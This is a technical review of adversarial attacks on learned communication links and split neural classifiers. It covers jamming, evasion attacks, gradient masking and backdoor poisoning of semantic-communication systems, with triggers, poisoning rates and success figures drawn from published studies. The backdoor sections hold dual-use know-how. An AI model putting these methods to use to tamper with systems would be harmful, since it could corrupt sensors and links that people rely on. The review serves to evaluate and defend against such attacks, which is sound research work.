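If the transmitter and receiver share no secret, a jammer that knows the code and the transmitted codeword can stop communication with only half the signal's power. When the transmitter sends x, the jammer picks another codeword x′ and sends (x′ − x)/2. The receiver gets (x + x′)/2, which is halfway between the two codewords, so it can only guess which one was sent. Long random codewords are almost perpendicular, so x′ − x has about twice the power of a codeword. Halving the amplitude divides that power by four, which leaves about half the power of a codeword.

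Even a very noisy view of the signal helps the jammer. When the jammer has half the signal's power and the sender and receiver share no secret, the capacity is 0.79 if the jammer sees nothing. It falls to 0.61 if the jammer sees a copy of the signal with noise nine times as strong, and to 0.50 if the noise and signal are equally strong. Zhang, Vatedka and colleagues contrast this with channels on which the jammer flips a limited number of bits, where a sufficiently noisy view does not help the jammer.

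Real attackers mostly fall between these extremes, and *Codes for Adversaries*, a 2024 monograph by Dey, Jaggi and colleagues, reviews these intermediate cases. An attacker near a real radio link usually has a noisy view of the signal and has to transmit before the block is complete. The capacities above depend on the powers, the jammer's view and the shared secret, not on whether engineers wrote the code by hand or trained it.

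### Separation with an attacker present

Capacity is a limit on sending bits, so these results leave open whether compressing first and coding afterwards is still as good as joint coding under attack. *Coding into a source*, by Agarwal, Sahai and Mitter, nearly settles this for long blocks. Suppose a link of any design delivers a source to within distortion D despite an attacker. The paper proves that, if the two ends share randomness, the same link can carry bits reliably at any rate below R(D), the number of bits per source symbol needed to describe the source that accurately.

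The proof turns the joint link into a channel for bits:

- the transmitter and receiver use their shared randomness to generate a list of sequences that look statistically like the source, one for each possible message;
- the transmitter feeds the sequence for its message into the link, and the attacker, seeing what looks like ordinary source data, can do no more damage than usual;
- the receiver looks for a sequence on the list within distortion D of the output, and at rates below R(D) there is almost never more than one.

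The transmitter can then compress the source to slightly fewer bits than R(D) and send those bits over this channel. This separated design has almost the same distortion as the joint link against the same attacker. *Equivalence perspectives in communication, source-channel connections and universal source-channel separation* (2009) contains a related theorem for an unknown channel from a given set, again with shared randomness. In the long run, a separated design can match whatever robustness a joint one achieves.

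The distortion guarantee must hold with near certainty over long blocks, not just on average. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an attacker who tosses a coin once. If it lands heads, every bit of a random binary source gets through forever, and if it lands tails, the receiver gets only zeros. On average a quarter of the bits are wrong, but nobody can communicate reliably over such a link. The 2026 experiments measure average distortion, so they don't establish the kind of guarantee this theorem requires.

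The shared randomness also has to stay secret and change from block to block, or the attacker could learn the list. The theory could apply to a sensor that reports on thousands of recordings at a time, if error is measured by counting wrong labels, but not to one that must identify each radar pulse immediately.

### Short blocks

There is a theoretical case for joint coding when blocks are short. *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime* (Kostina and Verdú, 2012) analyses random noise without a jammer. Some source blocks need more bits than others, and some stretches of the channel carry fewer. A separated design needs a reserve for each problem, while a joint design can share one reserve between them because the two rarely happen at once.

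Suppose the two kinds of variation are equally large and the system is allowed to fail once in a thousand blocks. By the standard approximation, the joint reserve is √2 × 3.09, or 4.4 standard deviations. The separated design must divide the permitted failures between its two parts, so its reserve is 2 × 3.29, or 6.6 standard deviations. Kostina and Verdú also find that sending source symbols one at a time, without coding across them, can beat both separated coding and joint random coding when blocks are short. This is somewhat encouraging evidence for DeepJSCC, which, like symbol-by-symbol transmission, doesn't use bits.

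*Minimax Theorems for Finite Blocklength Lossy Joint Source-Channel Coding over an AVC* (Vora and Kulkarni, 2019) treats communication in the presence of a jammer as a zero-sum game. The sender and receiver try to keep the distortion within a limit, and the jammer tries to push it over. The jammer can't see the codeword, and the encoder may make private random choices but shares no secret with the decoder. As blocks grow longer, the sender and receiver almost always win at rates below a threshold, and the jammer almost always wins above it.

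In the simpler case where the source must arrive without loss, a separated code is enough to prove that this threshold exists, but Vora and Kulkarni needed a joint code to describe what happens very close to it. This suggests that the advantage of pooling survives an attack, though they don't prove that every separated code falls short. Their codes are also carefully constructed, and a trained network may not have the same advantage.

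### Theorems about labels

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing*, study a classifier whose front part runs on a mobile device and the rest on a server. An attacker can alter the latent features sent between them. They claim to prove that the system becomes more robust if its latent features are smaller, up to a point, and if the network is split at a deeper layer. They also claim that attacks on the latent features do less harm than attacks on the input.

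Their theorems are about mutual information. I(Y;T) is the amount that the latent features T reveal about the label Y. An information bottleneck minimises I(X;T) − β·I(Y;T), which means keeping little about the input X and much about the label, with β setting the balance. Later layers can't add information about the label that earlier ones have lost, so

I(Y;X) ≥ I(Y;T) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ)

where Ŷ is the network's answer. From this, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues conclude that I(Y;T) measures the robustness of the latent features.

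Mutual information is a poor measure of performance under attack because it doesn't depend on the signal's scale. If a sensor sends +1 for BPSK and −1 for QPSK, the symbol fully reveals the label, which is one bit of information. Sending +0.001 and −0.001 instead still conveys one bit, but the attacker needs only a millionth of the power to flip the symbol. Mutual information also doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. An attacker who swaps every +1 and −1 reduces the accuracy to zero but leaves the mutual information at one bit.

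To support this, they attacked a small MNIST classifier and estimated the mutual information in five ways. All five estimates fell along with the accuracy as the attack grew stronger. However, a label with ten equally likely values carries at most 3.3 bits, and two of the methods never gave an estimate below 5. Those two methods give upper bounds, so their estimates can exceed 3.3 bits, but bounds this loose provide almost no information about the true amount.

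The theorem about the size of the latent features reads

I(Y;T_adv) = I*(Y;T) − O(|T||Y|/√n)

where T_adv stands for the attacked features, I* is the ideal mutual information, |T| and |Y| are the numbers of values that the features and the label can take, and n is the number of examples. The last term comes from a result in statistics. Someone who estimates mutual information from n ordinary examples will be wrong by at most about this amount. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues argue that attackers want to reduce performance, so an attack must push the information to the bottom of this range.

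That step doesn't follow, because estimation error comes from having a limited number of ordinary examples, whereas an attacker changes the features themselves. The formula doesn't include attack strength. In the MNIST experiment, a tenfold increase in strength reduced accuracy under the latent attack from 98.9% to 20.6%, although |T|, |Y| and n stayed the same.

The term can also be far larger than the information in the label. The spectrum sensor sends two numbers, which have 65,536 possible combinations at eight bits each. With two labels and 4,000 training examples, |T||Y|/√n is about 2,070, while the label carries one bit.

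Small latent features reduce the attacker's advantage over random interference. This is a better argument for them, but a smaller advantage doesn't make the system stronger. Suppose a transmitter repeats a decision, +1 or −1, over k symbols and the receiver adds them up. Errors from random noise become rarer as k grows. An attacker who knows the decision can reverse it by sending the opposite symbols with slightly more power, and the power needed per symbol doesn't depend on k. Reducing k therefore narrows the gap between noise and attack only by making noise more harmful.

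The comparison between input and latent attacks assumes that both introduce the "same level of distortion", and its conclusion depends on the definition of distortion. For the latent attack, distortion is the label information lost between the original input and the attacked features. For the input attack, it is the information lost between the attacked input and its features, which leaves out any information the attacker destroyed in the input itself.

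Suppose the input reveals one bit about the label and the distortion is 0.3 bits in both cases. The latent attack leaves 0.7 bits. An input attack that also destroys 0.2 bits before the network processes the input leaves only 0.5. The input attack is more damaging here because the premise omits part of its damage. The theorem about deeper cuts has the same flaw, since its proof repeats this argument with an earlier layer in place of the input.

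An attacker also can't set two attacks to cause equal information loss. In the MNIST experiment, Zhang, Abdi and colleagues instead limited how much each pixel value or latent feature could change. At a limit of 0.05, accuracy was 78.6% under the input attack and 88.6% under the latent attack. But pixel values run from 0 to 1, while latent features have no fixed range. Doubling all the features and halving the weights that receive them would leave every answer unchanged but halve the strength of the same latent attack. A radio link with a fixed transmit power removes this ambiguity, because researchers can state the attack's strength as a PSR.

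## Experiments that vary what is sent and where the network is divided

Zhang, Abdi and colleagues also tested whether latent features are harder to attack than the input in large image classifiers, a question the theorems about those features leave open. They kept the classification task fixed and varied where the network is divided between a device and a server, and how much data passes between them. Such experiments come closer to isolating the effect of joint design on a classifier's robustness than comparisons of whole links do.

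### Moving the cut

The experiments used VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152, each with and without an added compression layer. The attacker alters the latent features on their way from the device to the server. Zhang and colleagues tried ten attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the networks had classified correctly. Four use the network's gradients, and six use only its scores or labels.

The table gives the success rate of PGD, the stronger of the two attacks tried at several depths. The budget is the largest change the attacker may make to any single number.

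| Network | Budget | Input | After first block | After third block | After last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.003 | 98.8% | 50.3% | 22.3% | 6.5% |
| VGG16 | 0.015 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 35.2% |
| ResNet152 | 0.003 | 88.1% | 65.5% | 43.1% | 1.6% |
| ResNet152 | 0.015 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.5% | 7.3% |

At the smaller budget, every deeper cut makes the attack less successful. At the larger one, only the last cut gives much protection.

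Changing where a network is divided does not change its weights. It changes what an attacker on the connection between the two parts can do, but an attacker who can alter the input photograph still succeeds 98.8% of the time against VGG16.

The budgets may also not be comparable, because latent features have no fixed range. If the features after the last block were five times as large as those after the third, a fair test would give the attacker five times the budget at the last cut. For VGG16, that means comparing 35.2% with 22.3%, which makes the deeper cut look weaker. For ResNet152, it means comparing 7.3% with 43.1%, and the deeper cut still looks much stronger, so the ResNet152 result is more convincing.

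An attacker who controls the connection doesn't have to make small changes and could replace the whole message. The limit on the size of changes comes from attacks on images, where a person might notice a larger change, but nobody looks at latent features. Zhang and colleagues reasonably defend the limit as a standard test of resilience.

Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, describe the effect of such an attack, which Yousefi, Mounesan and Debroy (2025) introduced in *AdVAR-DNN*. The attacker knows nothing about the classifier:

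- first, the attacker records features on their way to the server and trains a variational autoencoder on them, a network that compresses data into a short code and generates realistic data from such codes;
- when a new message arrives, the attacker blends its code z₀ with a randomly drawn code z₁, giving (1 − ν)z₀ + νz₁, where ν sets the strength of the attack;
- the autoencoder turns the blend back into features, and the attacker sends those on.

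Yousefi and Debroy report that this attack works better at deeper cuts, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues found. But their success rates are high even at ν = 0, when the attacker blends in nothing. AlexNet, cut at layer 3, then gave wrong answers 83% of the time, which means the autoencoder's poor copies cause much of the damage. At ν = 0.2, success against VGG19 fell from 83% at layer 12 to 49% at layer 20, although the server's average confidence rose from 42% to 83%.

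Both findings about depth could be right, because deep features may resist small changes and still be easy to forge. If the device runs the entire network, for example, the message is just a label, and the attacker only has to send a different one. *Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) describes another vulnerability, which arises when an attacker intercepts features in transit, even if both halves of the network are hidden.

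### Sending fewer numbers

Zhang and colleagues also changed the width of the compression layer in ResNet152. With 12 channels, the network classified 77.47% of images correctly, close to the original network's 78.31%, and attacks on the features succeeded less often than without the layer. Narrowing the layer to 3 channels lowered accuracy to 70.01% and made most attacks more successful.

They attribute this to the lost accuracy. A classifier that has discarded useful information may be closer to misclassifying the images it still gets right. But retraining can also change the scale of the features, so part of the difference between widths may come from attacks that are stronger or weaker relative to that scale. None of these experiments includes a radio channel, whose power limit would fix the scale.

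Zhang and colleagues also compared six ways of compressing the features. Four train a narrow layer into the network, and the other two apply JPEG-style compression or simple rounding to the features of an unmodified network. The four trained methods showed a much larger gap between attacks on the input and attacks on the features. However, they were tested with only two attacks, Square Attack and Triangle Attack, because rounding can spoil the gradients that stronger attacks need. Both search a restricted set of perturbations, and both had already done poorly against compressed features. These two attacks may simply be poorly suited to the trained layers.

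With an ordinary image codec, the order of compression and attack matters. Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026), in *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, tested attacks on classifiers before and after JPEG compression. In one example on CIFAR-100, an FGSM attack on the original photographs reduced accuracy to 23.4%, and compressing the attacked photographs raised it to 45.9%. A conventional link also applies lossy compression after the camera captures an image, so it may remove some of a perturbation already present, at least when the attacker ignores the compression, as in this example.

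Attacking after compression did more harm, and Evans and colleagues conclude that compression brings images closer to the boundary between classes. Their main comparison, 23.4% for ordinary FGSM against 8.5% for FGSM after JPEG, seems to mix attack budgets. Their table of results by budget lists the 8.5% at a budget where ordinary FGSM leaves 10.0%. At equal budgets the gap is between 0.7 and 3.9 percentage points, some of which may be due to compression alone. The attacker also alters the decompressed image, which on a conventional link would require access to the receiver.

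### Classifiers with and without a bottleneck

Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, kept the attacker at the input and changed the network instead. They compared three kinds of classifier:

- an ordinary one, trained only to predict labels;
- one with a shallow bottleneck, where a small encoder replaces roughly the first 1% of the network and learns to reproduce the early features of a pretrained classifier;
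- one with a deep bottleneck just before the final layer, trained on the labels with an information-bottleneck objective.

The deep version is the closest to a jointly trained system. It needs 32 bits per CIFAR-10 image, or about 0.03 bits per pixel, while the shallow version needs about 580 bits per image. The shallow encoder is more realistic for a cheap device because it has only 100,000 to 150,000 parameters.

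The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. EAD is similar but tends to change fewer pixels, and JSMA makes large changes to the most influential pixels.

| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Shallow bottleneck | Deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 |
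| Carlini–Wagner | 87.0 | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| EAD | 85.5 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| JSMA | 87.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 |

(The classifiers averaged 85.3% on unattacked images, so this one must have started above average to lose 87 points.)

Taken at face value, the results contradict the claim that training for the task makes a classifier fragile. Both bottlenecks lost much less accuracy under attack than the ordinary classifier. The deep bottleneck lost less than the shallow one in 35 of the 36 combinations of network, dataset and attack. Furutanpey and colleagues suggest that a deeper network has more chances to discard irrelevant detail, including the perturbation. But the deep version also sends about an eighteenth as many bits and is trained on labels, so its advantage may not come from depth.

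This effect of depth differs from the one in the VGG16 experiment, where a deeper cut leaves fewer layers for the attacker to exploit. Here the attacker always starts at the image and can exploit the whole network.

### When a crude attack beats a careful one

FGSM is the least harmful attack in the table against the ordinary classifier and by far the most harmful against both bottlenecks. This is suspicious because FGSM takes only one step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack takes many and adjusts its direction along the way. With the same knowledge and budget, a many-step attack should do at least as well as FGSM, since it could also reach the point that FGSM reaches.

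The usual explanation for such a reversal is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer guides the attacker well but the classifier has not become robust. Rounding is one cause. A value of 2.3 still rounds to 2 after a small change, so the gradient there is zero, even though a push past 2.5 might change the label. Hard bits leave FGSM without a gradient on a conventional link in the same way. A bumpy loss surface has a similar effect, because an attacker taking small steps can stop at the top of the nearest bump, while a single large step goes past it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists two warning signs of masking that are relevant here: one-step attacks that outperform iterative ones, and attacks of unlimited size that still sometimes fail.

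Both signs are present here, but neither is conclusive. Furutanpey and colleagues measured considerably larger perturbations from FGSM than from Carlini–Wagner or EAD, so the budgets weren't equal. The Carlini–Wagner attack could have made larger changes because it has no fixed limit, but it penalises distance, and a heavy penalty can make it stop early. Still, the attack removed nearly all of the ordinary classifier's accuracy, and FGSM produced perturbations that harmed the bottleneck versions.

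Another explanation from Furutanpey and colleagues is that bottlenecks are more robust to strong changes in a few pixels than to faint changes in many. The JSMA results support this, because JSMA made larger total changes than FGSM but did less damage. However, JSMA also uses derivatives to choose its pixels, so masking could weaken it too.

*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a weak attack can overstate robustness. Räber and colleagues placed learned image compressors in front of a separately trained ImageNet classifier. With a compressor called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.7% without an attack and 78.8% under a ten-step PGD attack that used the compressor's own gradient. Replacing that gradient with random numbers made almost no difference, so the gradient had been of no use to the attacker. When Räber and colleagues trained another network to imitate the compressor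 and used the imitation's gradient instead, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

Some of the robustness was real. One compressor can be set to make its output look more like a natural photograph. Under a 400-step attack, the classifier kept 19.2% accuracy with the realistic setting and 7.7% with the plain one. Before the attack, its accuracy was 62.0% and 46.1%, respectively.

Masking also affects information-bottleneck classifiers like the deep version in the table. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), only 17 of 30 attacks made such a classifier give the attacker's chosen label, while every attack succeeded against ordinary classifiers. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) re-examined such claims in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*. On MNIST, accuracy eventually fell to zero as they restarted PGD from more random points. On CIFAR-10,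 under a much stronger set of attacks, ordinary classifiers fell to zero accuracy, while some bottleneck classifiers kept up to 15.8%. The results varied so much between training runs that Korshunova and colleagues called them inconclusive.

The figures from Furutanpey and colleagues are therefore lower bounds on the damage. The deep bottleneck loses at least 39.5 points to perturbations of the size FGSM used, and a stronger attack might remove the remaining accuracy. Even if the model showed none of the usual signs of gradient masking, that would not prove much, since *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence that showed none of them and still owed most of its apparent robustness to masking.

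In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) took speech recordings altered to mislead a recogniser and passed them through a codec before transcribing them. Neural codecs describe sound with entries from a series of codebooks, each encoding what the previous ones missed, so using fewer codebooks sends less data. When the attack did not account for the codec, an intermediate number of codebooks often worked best. The Whisper recogniser got 10.5% of words wrong with the neural codec EnCodec and 19.2% with Opus, a conventional codec, at the same bitrate.

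Prescott and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the codec and five times the budget, but the error rate with EnCodec was only 7.1%. This was less damage than the weaker attack had done, which suggests that the stronger attack was not being optimized effectively through the codec. They then replaced the hard choice of a codebook entry with a weighted average of entries while computing the gradient. The new attack did much more damage when the codec used few or medium numbers of codebooks, and the advantage of medium compression largely disappeared. There is no equivalent attack for Opus, so the comparison between learned and conventional codecs remains unresolved.

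### Attacking the compressor itself

Furutanpey and colleagues also tried an attack designed for generative models, which many task-oriented systems use to compress and recover data. The attacker alters an image so that the encoder represents it like a different target image, rather than targeting the classifier's output. Any component that runs after the encoder then works from the wrong representation. They tested this on MNIST with the digit 1 as the target.

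| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, deep bottleneck | Images labelled "1", ordinary | Images labelled "1", deep bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 61.6% | 52.3% | 927 | 1,802 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 72.7% | 879 | 1,126 |
| ResNet-101 | 33.2% | 34.7% | 448 | 1,641 |

Two of the three bottleneck networks lost more accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, and all three answered "1" more often. Furutanpey and colleagues conclude that a task-oriented system can resist familiar attacks better but still have a larger attack surface, because its generative compressor gives attackers something new to exploit.

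The numbers support this only weakly. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 genuine 1s, so the ResNet-50 bottleneck's 1,126 answers of "1" don't show that the attack reached its target. ResNet-18 gave 667 more answers of "1" than there are genuine 1s, a surplus equal to about 7.5% of the 8,865 other digits. The attack caused the classifier to make errors much more often than it made it answer "1". An ordinary classifier also has no compressor to attack, and Furutanpey and colleagues don't explain how they produced the attack images for it. If they reused images computed against the bottleneck version, the ordinary classifier had the easier test.

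Their reasoning is still sound, because robustness to four attacks on a classifier is little evidence of robustness to an attack with another goal. But the attacker still enters through the image, so the experiment is evidence of sensitivity to a new attack method rather than of a new entry point.

The weakness can also occur without joint training. In *Bitstream Collisions in Neural Image Compression via Adversarial Perturbations*, Madden, Dorje and Li (2025) altered images with different content until a learned compressor turned them into identical bits. No classifier at the receiver could tell such images apart, however it was trained. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026), a survey, also notes that attacks on a learned codec can affect the vision systems that use its output. An engineer who keeps the classifier separate but replaces JPEG with a learned codec takes on the same risk.

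The risk depends on the attacker's goal. *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing learned codecs, finds generative codecs especially vulnerable when the measure is image quality. It attributes this to their reliance on a representation of the whole image, which a small perturbation can shift. But Räber and colleagues found realistic generative codecs harder to attack when the measure was the classifier's accuracy. A codec can reconstruct a tree with the wrong leaves, and a classifier can still label it correctly as a tree.

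## Training-time attacks: experiments with backdoors and poisoned data

A backdoor attacker tampers with training to choose the network's weakness in advance, whereas an evasion attacker has to work with whatever network training produced. Several research groups have planted backdoors in learned communication systems, and most found that the attack works better when the link works better. This is the most direct evidence that link quality and exposure to attack can rise together. But the same thing may well happen with a conventional link, which none of the experiments included.

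### A rotated signal with a false label

In the backdoor attack on the spectrum sensor, the attacker rotates some BPSK training recordings by π/5 (36 degrees), labels them QPSK, and later transmits BPSK with the same rotation. Sagduyu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training samples and averaged accuracy over SNRs from 0 to 10 dB.

| Share poisoned | Accuracy on rotated BPSK | Accuracy on ordinary BPSK | Accuracy on ordinary QPSK |
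|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

More poison makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. Going from 10% to 40% lowers accuracy by another 7 points on rotated signals, but also by 9 points on ordinary BPSK. Ordinary BPSK suffers because noise sometimes hides whether a signal is rotated, and the system labels more of these ambiguous signals QPSK as more BPSK recordings carry the QPSK label. If the two signal types are equally common, overall accuracy falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, which an operator might miss, but the accuracy gap between the two types grows from 4 points to 16, which an operator is much more likely to notice.

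At 10%, the attack is probably well hidden, because the poisoned system's average accuracy matches the 0.91 that the unpoisoned system scored under mild Gaussian noise in the evasion experiment. The comparison relies on that experiment because this table has no row for an unpoisoned system.

However, 10% is a lot of data. If the share refers to the whole training set of 4,000 recordings, the attacker relabels 400 of them, or about one BPSK recording in five, and at 40% the attacker relabels four in five.

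The study also doesn't report a control test of how an unpoisoned system classifies rotated BPSK, and the rotation alone may cause some of the errors. Squaring a snapshot doubles its angle, so the squares of rotated BPSK average to a complex number with length 1 and angle 72 degrees. That point is 1.18 from the ordinary BPSK average of 1 and 1.00 from the QPSK average of 0, so an unpoisoned classifier that picked the nearer average would label the signal QPSK. The trained networks may use some other summary of the signal, but without the control we can't tell how many of the errors come from the poisoning.

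The trigger also requires a stable phase at the sensor. If ordinary BPSK signals arrived at every possible angle, a 36-degree rotation would not distinguish triggered signals from ordinary ones.

### Better links deliver triggers better

The attack on the spectrum sensor became more effective as the SNR rose at the sensor or on the link. Less noise at the sensor makes the rotation easier to recognise. Less noise on the link helps because the encoder has usually classified the signal before transmission, and link noise corrupts a false result as easily as a true one. With a single symbol sent over the link at 0 dB, even a perfect backdoor would fail about 8% of the time. A sensor that classified the signal itself and sent the label would show the same effect if its classifier had a backdoor.

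Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) examined the effect more closely with MNIST digits in *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks*. The trigger is a white plus sign near a corner of the image, covering 9 of its 784 pixels. The attacker adds it to some training images and changes their labels, for example from 4 to 9. As in the group's evasion study, the link and the classifier train in rounds.

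With 75 channel uses at 5 dB, the poisoned system gave the attacker's label to an average of 90.4% of marked images, ranging from 79.9% to 99.2% depending on the pair of digits. It still labeled most unmarked images correctly. The plus sign had little effect on a system trained on clean data, a control that the radio study lacks.

The attack succeeded more often as the SNR and the number of channel uses increased. Sagduyu and colleagues explain that a better link reproduces the image more accurately, including the plus sign that acts as the trigger. Increasing the number of channel uses from 25 to 100 made the attack much more successful but only slightly improved the accuracy of an unpoisoned system.

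The result isn't evidence against joint training, though. Joint training usually saves channel uses, so a separated link that sends the whole image would be at the more exposed end of the curve. But a narrow link protects only when the trigger itself has to cross it. In the spectrum-sensing system, the encoder can recognise the rotation at the sensor and send the symbol that means QPSK, so one channel use is enough for the attack.

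Arithmetic suggests that a good conventional link would deliver the plus sign just as well, although neither study tests this. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), leaving out the plus sign's nine white pixels on a black background causes a mean squared error of 9/784, or 0.0115. An image that arrives with a PSNR of 30 dB has an error of only 0.001, so the link must have reproduced the plus sign with at least 70% of its brightness, whether it used JPEG and an LDPC code or a neural network. With a conventional link, the attack would probably start working at the same SNR as the link itself, because of the cliff effect.

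The classifier can also be vulnerable without a learned link. Sagduyu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on a system with no radio link, in which a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign made a poisoned classifier label the sign as a speed-limit sign.

### Backdoors in the link

An attacker can also plant a backdoor outside the classifier. Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning*, attacked five learned links that reproduce images. The attack succeeds when the receiver outputs an image the attacker chose instead of the one the transmitter sent.

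Their own attack, SemBugger, uses an extra neural network to generate a faint pattern for each image. The attacker can add the pattern at four strengths, each of which produces a different picture. They compared SemBugger with three earlier attacks, one of which (SC Trojan) is the MNIST attack adapted to image reproduction. The table gives the range of success rates across the five links and four image datasets.

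| Attack | Success at 25 dB | Success at 5 dB |
|---|---|---|
| SC Trojan | 85–93% | 68–84% |
| BASS | 92–98% | 83–93% |
| IHTG | 92–98% | 84–92% |
| SemBugger | 99.9–100% | 94–98% |

In all 80 comparisons, covering every attack, link and dataset, the attack did better at 25 dB. The attacker also needs less poisoned data when the channel is better. With 5% of the training data poisoned, SemBugger succeeded about half the time at 25 dB and about 30% of the time at 5 dB. Compression also reduced attack success. On CIFAR-10, cutting the link's rate to a third lowered SemBugger's success rate from nearly 100% to between 88% and 90%.

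But image quality fell much further than attack success did. Without an attack, the links had a PSNR of 31 to 40 dB on the good channel and 14 to 24 dB on the bad one. A trigger survives a bad channel because the encoder can recognise it before the channel adds any noise. The encoder then needs to send only two bits to select which of four stored pictures the decoder shows. So lowering the transmit power until the trigger gets lost, as the MNIST study advises, may harm the user more than the attacker.

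For these success rates, Yang and colleagues count an output as a successful attack when its structural similarity to one of the attacker's pictures reaches a threshold, set at three standard deviations below the average similarity for unattacked outputs. Taken literally, this rule would count almost every unattacked output as a success. They report a success rate of zero for clean systems, so they probably meant three standard deviations above the average. Even then, an output could count as a success by resembling the target more than an unrelated image does, without being a good copy.

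Yang and colleagues also describe a 2024 attack on connected vehicles in which the trigger is an object that occurs naturally in the scene, rather than an artificial mark. The poisoned system removes that object from the image.

### When a bad channel is the trigger

*A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses the channel as the trigger, without altering the image. During training, the attacker sends some of the encoder's symbols through a simulated channel with much more noise or a different kind of fading, and trains the decoder to output a fixed picture for them. The backdoor then activates whenever the real channel has similar noise or fading, so a poor link can be more exposed than a good one.

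In the main experiment, the link works normally at 15 dB and shows the attacker's picture at −15 dB, where the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal. Training has stored this picture in the decoder's parameters, so the decoder only has to detect strong noise to produce it, even though it can't recover the transmitted image. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and more than 99% of the time on ImageNet. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, poisoning 1% of the training samples was enough for a success rate of at least 99.9%.

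Wan and colleagues also compared a noise trigger with two image triggers, again at 1% poisoning. The image triggers succeeded 93% of the time and the noise trigger 100%. They attribute the difference to the noise affecting every transmitted symbol, which makes it easier for the decoder to recognise.

Using fading as the trigger was less stealthy. On normal images, the poisoned link's PSNR was 3.4 to 5.9 dB below a clean link's, which means two to four times the squared error. An operator who measured image quality could see the difference, although Wan and colleagues describe the two as close and a separate classifier labeled images from both links about equally well.

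An attacker who wants to activate the noise trigger on demand needs a jammer. At −15 dB the jammer would ruin almost any link, with or without a backdoor. The backdoor helps the attacker by making the receiver show a convincing false picture instead of garbage. If the change in the channel occurs naturally, for example when a vehicle drives from open country into a city, the attacker doesn't have to transmit anything.

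A backdoor therefore depends on how clearly the receiver can detect its trigger, so a better link helps the attack if the trigger is in the data but hinders it if the trigger is the noise. A conventional receiver would normally report an error when its parity checks fail, so it would be a poor target for a backdoor triggered by noise, though Wan and colleagues didn't test one.

### Triggers added to the received signal

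An attacker can also transmit the trigger directly to the receiver. In *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026), two transmitters send CIFAR-10 images at the same time over the same 100 channel uses. The receiver has two decoders for each transmitter, one to reproduce the image and one to label it. All the networks train together.

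The trigger is a fixed sequence of 100 random complex numbers. During the poisoned part of training, the attacker adds it to the received signal and replaces the second transmitter's label with a chosen one, leaving the first transmitter's label correct. After training, the same waveform makes the receiver mislabel the second transmitter's images, while the first transmitter's images get the attacker's label at about the rate expected by chance (10%). Averaged over all settings, accuracy on signals without the trigger fell by 0.07%.

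A weak trigger can work because the receiver gets the whole trigger. A receiver that multiplies the signal by a known pattern of 100 numbers and adds up the products can raise the pattern's power by a factor of 100, or 20 dB, relative to everything that doesn't match. A trigger at −10 dB relative to the signal would then stand out. Sagduyu and colleagues don't examine what their decoder computes, but a similar computation would also explain why the attack is sensitive to timing. When the trigger arrived at a different offset from the one used in training, the success rate dropped to about chance. Training with five possible offsets restored 94.6% of the original success rate, and training with ten restored 91.5%.

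Here a learned receiver probably does make the system more vulnerable. Suppose a single transmitter sends QPSK over a conventional link without fading, with the experiment's SNR of 20 dB and the same trigger at −10 dB. The receiver would get roughly one bit in 800 wrong, error correction would fix those errors, and the trigger would never reach the classifier. But this is a calculation, and nobody has run the experiment. It also doesn't show that joint training is the cause, since a learned link with a separate classifier may let traces of the trigger through as well.

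### What the attacker has to control

The share of poisoned data says little unless we also know the attacker's role in training.

| Study | Victim | Trigger | Attacker's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagduyu and colleagues, spectrum sensing | Jointly trained classifier | Rotation of the sensed signal | Alters and relabels recordings |
| Sagduyu and colleagues, MNIST | Link and classifier trained in rounds | Nine pixels | Alters and relabels images |
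| Wan and colleagues | Learned link | Noise level or fading | Runs the whole training |
| Yang and colleagues | Learned link | Faint pattern in the image | Controls the training and its loss |
| Sagduyu and colleagues, two transmitters | Jointly trained link with label decoders | Waveform in the received signal | Alters the received signal and the labels |

An attacker who can only contribute images couldn't carry out the attacks by Wan and colleagues or by Yang and colleagues. A learned link is normally trained to reproduce its input, so a strange image only teaches it to reproduce strange images. To make the link output a false picture, the attacker has to change the target that the training program compares with the output. The realistic attacker is a company that trains the model for someone else, or a supplier whose trained network the operator installs.

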